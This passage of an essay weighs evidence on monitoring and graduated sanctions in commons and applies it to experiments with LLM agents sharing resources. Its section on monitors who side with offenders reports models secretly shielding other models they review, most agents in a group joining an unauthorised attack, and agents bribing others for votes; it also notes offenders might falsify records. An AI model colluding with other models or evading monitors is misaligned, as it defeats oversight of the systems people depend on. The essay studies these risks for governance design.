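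Comparisons of case studies can show that lasting commons tend to have monitors, but not that the monitors made them last. Experiments can show cause and effect, but the largest ones in real communities tested monitoring without penalties, and the best-known ones with penalties took place in university laboratories.

### Comparing the cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 studies on whether they supported Ostrom's eight principles, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism came from general arguments rather than studies of particular commons. Ostrom's admirers don't seem to account for the favourable average, since the 31 studies that never mentioned her principles averaged 3.97, against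 3.60 for the 60 that did, though that gap could easily be chance.

Cox and colleagues then went through 77 individual cases, recording which principles each commons followed and whether it had managed its resource well over the long term or clearly failed. The table gives the share that succeeded with and without four features that matter for AI agents.

| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
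|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Nested layers of governance | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Monitoring has more support than graduated sanctions. Cox and colleagues compared the cases that fit each principle (successes that followed it and failures that did not) with the cases that went against it. For every case against, there were 3.8 in favour of having monitors and 2.3 in favour of graduated sanctions. The ratio was far higher, at 11.7, for monitors who answer to the users. Nested governance had the lowest ratio, 2.0, and chance could plausibly explain its link with success.

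Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it matters whom the monitors answer to. The users of Jylachitti forest hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no say over them, and by the end of the study overuse was becoming a problem. A cloud company's program for monitoring its customers' agents is closer to the arrangement at Dhulikhel.

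Of three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that had graduated sanctions in their rules, only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. According to Current Conservation's *Role of Monitoring in Institutional Performance*, a summary of this comparison, enforcement worked best where the villagers had started managing the forest themselves. Some villages may hardly need penalties. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, the researcher Frances Cleaver found people who would rather spend time reaching agreement than setting up sanctions. The village that managed its water best also stood out for its farming and festivities.

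The figures for graduated sanctions rest on only 36 of the 77 cases, because the original researchers often did not mention how penalties worked. The missing information could change the result substantially. If ten successful commons among the excluded cases had no graduated sanctions, and researchers left this out because they didn't think to report a missing rule, the success rate without graduated sanctions would be 14 of 26, or 54 percent. The advantage of having them would then shrink from 40 percentage points to 11.

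### Principles that come together

Villages that appoint monitors usually also have clear boundaries, fair shares and somewhere to settle disputes. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) re-examined 69 of the same cases to see which combinations of principles were associated with success. Under their stricter test, a commons succeeded only if its resource had not deteriorated and its users had no trouble with conflict or trust. Like Cox and colleagues, they split the eight principles into 11 parts. Successful commons had 8.7 of the 11 on average, compared with 4.3 for failed ones, and every commons with 10 or 11 succeeded.

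To find the combinations, they used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a list of yes-or-no answers and searches for the shortest lists that go with success. Only 27 of the 69 cases had the complete list the method needs. The analysis produced four combinations, each with nine or ten of the 11 parts. Three include graduated sanctions, so success in the fourth did not depend on punishing in steps.

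Baggio and colleagues nevertheless rank graduated sanctions among the most important parts, alongside rules that suit local conditions and benefits that match what each user puts in. They do so mainly because failed commons rarely had graduated sanctions, even though successful commons had them less often than they had most of the other parts. Baggio and colleagues rate graduated sanctions more favorably than Cox and colleagues do, although the two teams worked from largely the same cases.

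The data cannot settle the disagreement. Eleven yes-or-no features can combine in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them. To isolate the effect of graduated sanctions, a researcher would need commons that match on the other ten features but differ on that one. Such pairs are rare when the features tend to occur together. Baggio and colleagues coded some cases differently from the earlier team. They lacked information on graduated sanctions for 30 percent of their cases, and for 60 percent of the fisheries. When they treated every missing answer as a no, and then as a yes, the successful combinations changed, and they warned against treating any one of them as a general recipe.

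A platform that borrows only monitoring and graduated sanctions from Ostrom to govern AI agents adopts two features where the human commons had nine or ten. The other features may not matter for agents, but the human cases don't show that, because so few of those commons had only monitoring and graduated sanctions.

### Survivors and reversed causes

Ostrom built her principles on commons that had lasted for generations. Suppose 80 percent of all villages once punished offenders with penalties that increased in steps, and this practice made no difference to whether a commons survived. About 80 percent of the surviving commons would still have it, and anyone who studied only survivors might conclude that it had helped them last. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias.

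Ostrom partly guarded against survivorship bias by studying failed systems as well as lasting ones. The later comparisons are better protected, since 30 of the 69 cases that Baggio and colleagues analysed were failures. Some bias probably remains, because researchers are least likely to have studied commons that collapsed within a few years. If many of those also had monitors and penalties, the true success rates of monitored commons are lower than the table suggests.

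Villagers may also turn to monitoring because their commons is already in trouble. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre examined 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards and impose fines when the forest was already doing badly. An earlier study by Agrawal and Gautam Yadama in the Kumaon Himalaya found that forests were in better condition the more months a guard had worked. Simply comparing forests with and without guards can therefore understate the benefit of guards, or overstate it if, say, villages with rich forests can more easily afford them.

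Mutual dependence may also produce both good monitoring and a healthy resource. Cox and colleagues cite Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that the successful groups in Ostrom's book were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". People who need one another's help at harvest, in illness and at funerals have many reasons to keep their word, and they find it easy to set up patrols. If Singleton and Taylor are right, patrols among strangers would achieve much less. Research that Cox and colleagues reviewed also found that commons tend to weaken as their users come to depend on outside markets instead of the resource. AI agents are less vulnerable to one another than villagers are, and their owners can often buy capacity elsewhere, so this objection is more serious for agents than survivorship bias is.

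Researchers can partly solve the problem by recording other differences between communities and allowing for them. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom argued that regular monitoring and sanctioning is necessary for managing any shared resource well, whatever its users are like, and said that hardly anyone had tested such claims beyond single cases. Their fuller test, published in 2005, covered 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly enforced their rules tended to have forests in better condition, whether or not the group was formally organised, close-knit or heavily dependent on the forest.

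In *Forest commons and local enforcement* (2008), Chhatre and Agrawal used data from nine countries to study how likely a forest was to be regrowing. Regrowth is a better measure than current condition because a forest that was in poor condition when villagers hired a guard can still regrow. Forests with more local enforcement were more likely to be regrowing, even after Chhatre and Agrawal allowed for the size of the group and the forest, how much people relied on it for subsistence or trade, and joint work to improve it. They describe the relationship as strong and positive but complex. However, villagers who care about their forest for reasons that no survey recorded might both police it and look after it in other ways, which could explain some of the link.

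### Six field trials

Random assignment removes that last doubt, because chance decides which communities get monitors. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries that introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and collected data in 347 others for comparison.

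| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Rivers and other surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
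| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country but China, the programme began with community workshops, usually led by a charity or other partner. The organisers then chose, trained and paid local monitors, who checked the resource with some technical help, such as water-level sensors. The monitors reported monthly or quarterly for at least a year. Residents heard the results through leaflets or meetings, and in most countries the resource's managers heard them too. The researchers judged success mainly by physical measurements, such as deforestation, water pollutants and wells' electricity use.

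Across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised people's satisfaction and knowledge, all by modest amounts. Purohit adds, in a summary of the same title for EGAP, the research network behind the trials, that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of harmful behaviour and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attribute to differences in the countries' existing institutions.

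Brazil was the clearest failure. In the other five countries, at least 80 percent of the chosen communities kept up monitoring in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer started, and the number dropped over the year. The partner organisations had a smaller local presence there, and the instruments did not work in some communities. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, a closer study of the 80 communities, found that adoption was less likely where leaders or the community as a whole had difficulty coordinating.

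Low uptake also makes any benefit from monitoring harder to detect. If only 40 percent of the communities chosen for monitoring take it up, and it cuts their water use by 10 percent, average use across all the chosen communities falls by just 4 percent. A platform for AI agents could avoid this problem by turning on logging for all of them.

These trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself reduces overuse, and that outsiders can introduce it. They did not test graduated sanctions, because the shared programme included no penalties. The monitors were paid and the trials lasted little more than a year, so nobody knows whether the communities would keep monitoring without the money.

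The trials found a modest effect, whereas in the case comparisons 76 percent of monitored commons succeeded, against 14 percent of the others. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a year's change in water use is not the same as the survival of a commons. But we would expect a smaller effect in the trials if part of the difference between the cases came from the kind of community that sets up monitoring on its own. The evidence on land tenure reforms points the same way. A systematic review for the Green Climate Fund pooled the causal evidence from developing countries and found no statistically significant average effect on deforestation, livelihoods or carbon stocks.

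### Penalties in the laboratory

The best causal evidence on penalties comes from the laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students repeatedly divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment paid less per token as the group put more into it, much as each boat catches less on a crowded fishing ground. When the students could neither talk to nor fine one another, the groups earned only about a fifth of what they could have earned from the shared investment.

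Groups whose members could pay a fee to fine one another but could not talk overused the resource less, and their earnings rose to more than a third of the maximum. After the fees and fines, though, they kept less than a tenth of the maximum, which is worse than having no penalties. Groups that could talk just once, without fines, earned more than half of the maximum. Groups that talked once and then chose to have a system of fines did best, keeping about 90 percent of the maximum after paying for enforcement.

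Talking let the eight people in each group agree how many tokens each would invest, which gave them a rule to enforce. A player who was fined then knew which promise they had broken, instead of having to guess what the others objected to. However, the groups that did best had also chosen their own fines, and groups willing to do so may have been more cooperative to start with.

Marco Janssen and colleagues published a more realistic version in 2010. Groups of five harvested tokens from a shared on-screen field in real time. Tokens grew back faster near other tokens, so anyone who cleared a patch slowed its recovery for everyone. Players were willing to pay to punish one another, but punishment did not improve the group's results unless they could also communicate. Both experiments suggest that AI agents need a way to agree on limits before penalising one another will do much good.

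Information sharing can also affect how much people take from a commons. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared a version of the commons game in which players had to share information with two in which they could choose whether to. A voluntary arrangement could lead to lower average extraction than the compulsory one, possibly because volunteering signals good faith and compulsory disclosure can't. If so, a log that every agent has to publish may expose offenders without doing much to build trust.

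Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens have compared graduated with uniform penalties in the laboratory, a comparison that is hard to make fair. A uniform fine of 5 and a graduated scale of 2, 5 and 8 both take 15 from someone caught three times, but the graduated scale takes only 2 from someone caught once. The choice therefore matters most for one-time offenders, who were the majority in Castellón. Ostrom expected a small first penalty to keep such people willing to follow the rules for years, and a laboratory session is too short to test that.

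### Punishing the cooperators

The hopeful argument assumes that punishers will target offenders. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published a test of this with 1,120 participants in 16 cities around the world. Players contributed to a common fund instead of taking from a shared resource, but the temptation is the same. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in the fund, and each token in the fund paid every player 0.4 tokens.

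If all four players contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens (0.4 × 80). A player who contributed nothing while the other three gave everything earned 44, or 12 more, by keeping 20 tokens and receiving 24 from the fund. After each round, players could spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent took three from the target. If the three contributors together spent five tokens, the player who withheld lost 15 and ended up with 29, three fewer than they would have earned by contributing.

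In some cities, such as Boston and Copenhagen, punishment worked in this way and contributions stayed high. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many players also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and less trust in the rule of law. Revenge is a plausible motive, since players punished for giving little could guess that the generous players had punished them.

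Even small penalties on contributors can undo the incentive to contribute. Suppose the player who withholds still loses 15 tokens, but players who contribute lose 6. Contributing then leaves 26 tokens and withholding leaves 29, so withholding is again the better choice. To prevent this, the penalty for withholding has to exceed the penalty for contributing by more than 12 tokens. Ostrom's game with the two herders had the same kind of condition.

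Valencia's irrigators reduced this risk by leaving fines to the syndic and appeals to the water court. The students in the laboratory experiments had no such court, and AI agents wouldn't have one either if they simply refused to deal with anyone they suspected. The experiments also can't show how often AI agents would penalise innocent rivals for gain, because the students had human feelings about fairness and revenge.

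### A trial that would settle the question

*Playing nice in the sandbox*, a laboratory study of trust in mixed groups, ends by recommending that researchers take such findings first to experiments in the field and then to large randomised trials. A trial that tested Ostrom's claim about penalties would start with communities that have no organised monitoring and assign them by lot to four arms:

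1. no change
2. monitors who answer to the users
3. the same monitors, with one fixed penalty for any breach
4. the same monitors, with penalties that start small and rise

The trial would have to run for several years and keep measuring the resource itself after the outside money stopped. It would also have to record who punished whom, to detect fines on people who had kept the rules. Comparing the second and third arms would isolate the effect of having penalties at all, and comparing the third and fourth would do the same for graduated sanctions.

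The main obstacle is the number of communities required. By a common rule of thumb, each arm needs 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, would take 400 communities in each arm, or 1,600 across four arms. The six monitoring trials together had 747. An effect half as large would require 6,400 in all, and the difference between fixed and rising penalties could easily be that small.

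If the communities with graduated sanctions kept more of their resource than those with monitors alone, and continued to after the payments ended, the evidence for penalties would no longer depend on which villages had adopted them. If they did no better, monitoring would deserve most of the credit that commons scholars have given to the two together. If every treated group fell back to the level of the unchanged communities once the payments ended, the most likely explanation would be that monitoring and penalties last only where the users want them.

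## Whether AI agents watch and punish one another effectively

Researchers can put AI agents through the same game hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which nobody is likely to do with penalties in 1,600 villages. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025. Typically, each agent is an LLM that receives the rules and the latest results as text and replies with a decision, such as how many fish to catch. Some of the games copy those that economists play with people, so the results can be compared directly. So far, agents have mostly done badly when they must give up something to punish another agent, and better when they only have to vote and the system carries out the penalty.

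### Paying to punish

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated the public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had run in 16 cities. In this game, everyone shares the common fund whether or not they contributed. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, with the same 20 tokens a round and the same three-token penalty for each token spent on punishing. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

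According to Teo, the option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to about 15. It lowered the agents' contributions at every model size, though only by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
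| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that the agents punished generous players more than stingy ones. Models of three of the six sizes clearly did this, as did many human players in Athens and Muscat. Only the largest model mainly punished players who gave little.

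These agents don't seem to have punished generous players out of revenge, as people may do. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the models also punished the most generous players in the first round, before anyone had a grievance. These models therefore seem unlikely to get into cycles of retaliation, but punishing generous players gives nobody a reason to contribute.

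Without punishment, human contributions fall over the ten rounds, so punishment has a lot of room to raise them, while the agents' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. This explains part of the contrast with people. Even so, with punishment, agents of every model size ended up contributing less than people do.

The direction of the targeting changed with model size and the wording of the instructions, and Teo asks for a replication before anyone relies on the result. The program that read the agents' replies treated any answer it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so some intended penalties may never have been applied. Qwen 2.5 is also only one family of small models, far behind the strongest ones of 2026.

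Teo also found that the largest model contributed more when told that the game might go on indefinitely than when told it would last ten rounds. But it contributed its usual amount in the final round at nearly every setting, even when the instructions said it was the last. It seems to have recognised the type of game without working out what would follow from each move. Such an agent would not foresee a penalty and hold back, and it would also miss the chance to take more for itself at the end, when nobody can respond. Stronger models may take that chance. Teo cites a benchmark in which Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they stopped cooperating in the last round.

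More reasoning can also make a model less generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game in which they could pay to sanction one another. Ng and Shen report that ordinary models had contribution rates of 69 to 94 percent, compared with 27 to 63 percent for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models explicitly concluded that they should free-ride. These figures measure contributions, not how well the models punished one another, but an agent that lets others pay into the fund will probably let others pay for enforcement too.

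Ng and Shen's own barter market is the longest of these tests. It lasted 200 rounds, with DeepSeek-V3 running all 18 agents. The table shows how much an honest agent earned on average over the whole run under each of the eight arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Cutting links | Agents drop partners that cheat and look for others | 1,352 |
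| Escalating fines | A program warns, then fines 2, 4 and 6 units, then suspends for three rounds | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Partners sign a deal with a 6-unit penalty for breaking it | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Everyone sees a running score of each agent's past trades | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims can pay 1 unit to file a complaint | 852 |
| Paying to punish | An agent spends 1 unit to take 3 from another | 685 |

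The market in which agents could pay to punish one another did worst. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, in which agents leave others to pay for punishment. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, this market should have done about as well as the one with talk only. It was also far behind in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers had added any disruptive agents (189 units against 318). Perhaps the agents punished partners who had done nothing wrong, or the threat of anonymous punishment made them trade less.

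Cutting links did much better. This is the penalty in the hopeful argument: others refuse to deal with an offender, and each refuser gives up only a trade that would probably have gone badly. Ng and Shen took the idea from a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut their links to cheats. But cutting links works only on an offender that needs partners. An agent can overuse a shared quota without anyone's consent, so the others have no link to cut.

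Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so some of the ranking may be chance. When they later tried to sabotage the mediation version, their first attempt raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent. They think the saboteurs brought in extra trade, but if chance can change the total that much, it could also explain the 12 percent lead of cutting links over talk. Chance is less likely to explain why paying to punish finished 43 percent below talk.

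### Rules that agents write for themselves

Ostrom's villagers set their own fines. Would AI agents do the same if they could? *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) placed groups of six agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in three settings: a small grid world where they gathered materials, a 40-turn public goods game and a trading market. In one version, the agents started with no rules. Every ten turns each agent could propose up to two, and the group chose which to adopt by majority vote. In another version, a search program had written the rules beforehand by generating many sets, testing them and building on the ones that scored best.

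None of the 30 groups that deliberated proposed that members pay to punish one another. They proposed minimum contributions, plans for redistribution and appeals to fairness. One of their rules took 5 percent from anyone who contributed too little, but no rule required a member to spend its own tokens to punish another.

The search program did arrive at costly punishment. Its rules for the public goods game told agents to contribute all ten of their tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. The fund grows by half and the six players share it equally, so each earns 15 if everyone contributes fully. A player who keeps its tokens while the others contribute earns 22.5, but each punisher takes 3 from it, so three punishers are enough to leave it worse off than if it had contributed. On a score that combined output, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.6,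 groups under these rules averaged 0.47, against 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions on its own members. As a general claim, this is hard to square with Törbel and Valencia, where such groups did adopt sanctions, and the game's design suggests a simpler reason. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player, so an agent that spent tokens on punishment came closer to removal. Only ten of the 30 groups played the game in which paying to punish was a listed move. The comparison also can't show how much of the higher score under the search program's rules came from punishment, because those rules told agents exactly how much to contribute as well.

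Punishment enforces bad rules as effectively as good ones. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that ten tokens put into the fund came back as only 7.5, the sensible choice was to contribute nothing. Agents under the fixed rules still had to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. They scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and could see that conditions had changed. The researchers suggest starting from the program's rules and letting agents amend them, which is close to Ostrom's third principle.

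### Imitation, voting and elected leaders

A group may also restrain itself because its members copy one another or agree on a limit. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated lake to test this in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. In each round, agents decide how hard to fish, see how a few others have fared, and may punish one of them at a loss to themselves. Then each agent proposes a norm for the group, and they vote to choose one. Unlike in most such games, the agents aren't told how their choices affect their results, so they have to work it out from what happens.

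Gupta and colleagues ran the lake simulation with ten programs that followed fixed formulas. When they switched punishment off at round 15, the fish stock fell faster. They then ran it with seven LLMs, ten times per condition, for up to 50 rounds. Some groups started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones. A run ended early if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

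Model size mattered most when the fish grew back slowly. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer if they began with altruistic norms, while groups running on smaller models emptied the lake early whatever norms they began with. The statistical support for this pattern is weak, since only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed clearly from each other. When the fish grew back quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its target as it went and often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious targets and lasted about 30 rounds.

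DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success complicates the finding that reasoning makes models selfish. In a public goods game, a free-rider can earn more than the others in every round. But an agent that empties a shared lake loses its future catch along with everyone else, so a model that thinks further ahead has more reason to take less.

To find out what helped groups last, Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both with three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups with imitation alone about 18, and groups with voting alone 27. Voting did even better among agents that started out selfish, probably because copying whoever caught the most fish would have spread overfishing. But the researchers never removed punishment from the LLM groups, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' penalties had any effect.

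Elected leaders can also help without the power to punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight agents, and some of 20, fished a shared stock for six cycles. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the start of each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner saw everyone's catch, reported on it and opened the discussion, but could not fine anybody.

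Across all the models, groups with elected leaders survived 129 percent longer than groups without leaders and were 55 percent better off. They also survived 35 percent longer than groups with a fixed leader, mainly because they could avoid being stuck with a bad one. Among the GPT-4o groups told to be truthful, those with a fixed leader instructed to compete with the others lasted an average of 1.1 of the 6 cycles. Those with a fixed leader instructed to value the group's gains lasted 5.8 cycles, longer than the average of 4.5 under elected leaders.

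The main weakness is that the candidates differed from ordinary members. The researchers' instructions gave each candidate a degree of concern for others, and every elected group included at least one candidate who cared about the group. Ordinary members had no such instructions, and groups without leaders consisted only of them. When the stock was full, each agent in a group of eight could safely catch 6.25 units, but the more generous candidates took much less, often between 3 and 5. Some of the gain attributed to elections may therefore come from adding agents that fish less.

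These results resemble those of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiments, in which students managed a shared investment better after talking once than when they could fine one another but not talk. Agreeing on a limit also helps agents, at least while nobody in the group is determined to ignore it.

### A manager who can punish

Another option is to give one agent, a manager, the power to punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. The manager saw what each member contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, it could spend up to ten of its own tokens on punishment and up to ten on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from a member.

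A member who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 13.6, because each token it puts in returns only 0.32 to it. The manager can take away at most 30 tokens a round. If two members withhold everything, it can take 15 from each, which makes withholding a loss for both, but if three do, it can take only 10 from each, and all three still gain.

Seyedin and colleagues tested six models from different companies, with five runs per set-up. Without a manager or any communication, groups of Grok 3 contributed 16 percent of the time and groups of Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, the Grok groups always contributed and the Qwen groups did so between 56 and 76 percent of the time. The manager may have added little, because the agents in those runs could also talk to one another, and in separate runs talk alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent.

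Mixed groups give a cleaner test, because the agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each of six groups combined five of the six models. With an elected manager, every group contributed at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, the five groups that included Qwen contributed 9 to 19.5 percentage points less often, and the group without Qwen hardly changed. Four Claude agents could keep one Qwen agent contributing for all 20 rounds without a manager, but groups with both Qwen and Grok could not control those two.

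The measure counts any contribution above zero, so Claude's groups scored 100 percent without a manager even though they contributed only half their tokens. Each set-up was also run only five times. In two sets of runs with the same design, with neither manager nor talk, Gemini groups contributed 96 percent of the time in one and 55.5 percent in the other. The drop in the mixed groups is smaller than that gap, but it appeared in all five groups with Qwen, so chance is a less likely explanation.

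The workers' model seems to have mattered more than the manager's. Qwen workers contributed between 91 and 95 percent of the time under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager, while Claude and Grok workers contributed every time, even under a Qwen manager. On this evidence, a platform would gain more from choosing its agents carefully than from choosing its enforcer carefully, though an open network can't choose its agents.

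### Taking back the catch

The clearest success for enforcement comes from a fishing game. In *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), researchers added one greedy outsider to a group of LLM agents that had been sharing a fish stock. The stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't prevent it. The researchers then let the agents vote, and if a majority voted against an agent, the system immediately returned its catch to the stock. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later worked less well.

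A simple example shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Four members take 10 tonnes each and an outsider takes 50, which leaves 10.

| Response | Fish at the start of the next round | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 tonnes | Still fishing, with 50 tonnes |
| Expulsion | 20 tonnes | Gone, with 50 tonnes |
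| Return of the catch one round later | 70 tonnes | Still fishing, with nothing |
| Immediate return of the catch | 100 tonnes | Still fishing, with nothing |

If nobody responds, the outsider can easily take the remaining 20 tonnes in the second round. Expelling the outsider prevents that, but the nearly empty lake takes three more rounds to recover even if the members stop fishing. Returning the catch before the fish breed repairs all the damage. It also leaves the outsider with no profit, so nobody has to work out how large a fine would deter it. The detectives near Mount Fuji used the same method when they took back an offender's cut grass.

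A vote also avoids most of the problem of agents leaving punishment to others, because each agent only has to vote and the system carries out the punishment. The deliberating agents who wouldn't write punishment into their rules when it required a sacrifice from the punisher did accept a deduction that required none, and voting requires no more of them. This arrangement combines two of the rival views, because the agents decide who has offended and a system that people built acts on the decision.

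Voting to take back what an agent has taken suits only some shared resources. A system can return unspent money to a budget or cancel a reservation for machines that nobody has used yet, but it can't return processor time that an agent has already used. A system that can take back an agent's share could probably also have capped it beforehand, so voting adds most where nobody can say in advance how much each agent should take.

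The experiment used eight runs, or seeds, for its comparisons. A difference this large would have been unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.015), but eight runs can easily miss rare failures. If the vote failed in one run out of ten on average, there would still be a 43 percent chance of seeing no failures in eight runs.

Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. More capable agents may therefore be able to partly restrain offenders without formal penalties. But talk works only on an offender that responds to it, so the researchers favour a penalty that doesn't depend on the offender's cooperation.

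Automatic penalties can also be too lenient. In Ng and Shen's market, a program adapted from governance graphs fined agents, opening a case when an agent cheated in more than 40 percent of its recent trades or cheated the same partner three times in five rounds. An agent that cheated in one trade out of three could keep cheating without triggering a case if it varied its victims. Returning the goods from each bad trade would close this gap, and mediation came close to this by making cheating impossible in the trades it handled.

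### Monitors who side with offenders

All these arrangements work only if the agents that watch, vote or manage are willing to act against an offender. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers at two Californian universities found that leading models sometimes shielded other models they were reviewing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. Neither case involved agents policing a shared resource, but both are reasons to doubt that an agent with access to the records will use them against another agent.

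Good records don't help if the agent reading them doesn't report violations. In the earlier example, where logs expose 99 grabs in 100, a fine of just over 10 units deters a grab worth 10. If the monitor reports only half of what it sees, the chance of a penalty falls to 49.5 percent and the fine has to exceed 20. If it reports one grab in ten, the fine has to exceed 101. Adding monitors would help, unless they are copies of one model that all fail to report the same grabs.

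Voting has a similar weakness. It worked in the fishing game because the group had an interest in stopping the offender, who was a single outsider. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the 1,200 agents took part. If all the agents had voted on a penalty, the participants could have blocked it or turned it on the agents who refused to join.

In Seyedin and colleagues' elections for manager, candidates also sent private messages offering rewards for votes. Only Claude and Qwen did this when the job was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did when the manager received five extra tokens a round. The parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Elections didn't correct the problem, because groups that ran on a single model never voted out their first elected manager, and only four of 48 elections in mixed groups changed the manager.

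Castellón's farmers were offered a share of the fine to encourage them to accuse their neighbours, and Ng and Shen's court offered a similar reward. A victim paid 1 unit to complain and received 3 if the court agreed, while a mistaken complaint cost 2 more. Complaining was therefore worthwhile for anyone at least 60 percent sure of winning, and a real victim should have been much surer than that because the court judged from a public record of trades. The agents still seldom complained despite the reward, though the fine for a mistaken complaint may have put them off.

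The monitor in the governance-graph experiment was an ordinary program, which has no loyalties. But a program can check a cap more easily than it can judge what an agent's task required, so a platform would probably use another model for that judgement. Choosing a model from a different developer might reduce the risk of favouritism, but there is little evidence yet.

### What the experiments leave untested

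Most of these agents ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and it is hard to predict how stronger ones would behave. The largest Qwen model chose its targets better than the smaller ones, and Anthropic's newer models could partly persuade an outsider. Reasoning models contributed less to a common fund but did well in the lake simulation. A capable offender in a real data centre might also be able to falsify the record or disguise what it took. This was impossible in the public goods games and the market, where software recorded every move correctly.

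The stakes were also artificial. An agent in these games loses only a number in its instructions, which is no use to it once the game ends, whereas a Castellón farmer could lose a crop. The games may make agents look more cooperative than they would be with a job to finish, because generosity is easy when nothing depends on the result. They may also make penalties look weaker than they would be in practice, because a real fine would reach the agent's owner, who could change its instructions or shut it down. No owner had money at risk in any of the experiments, and none will in AgentCity's planned test.

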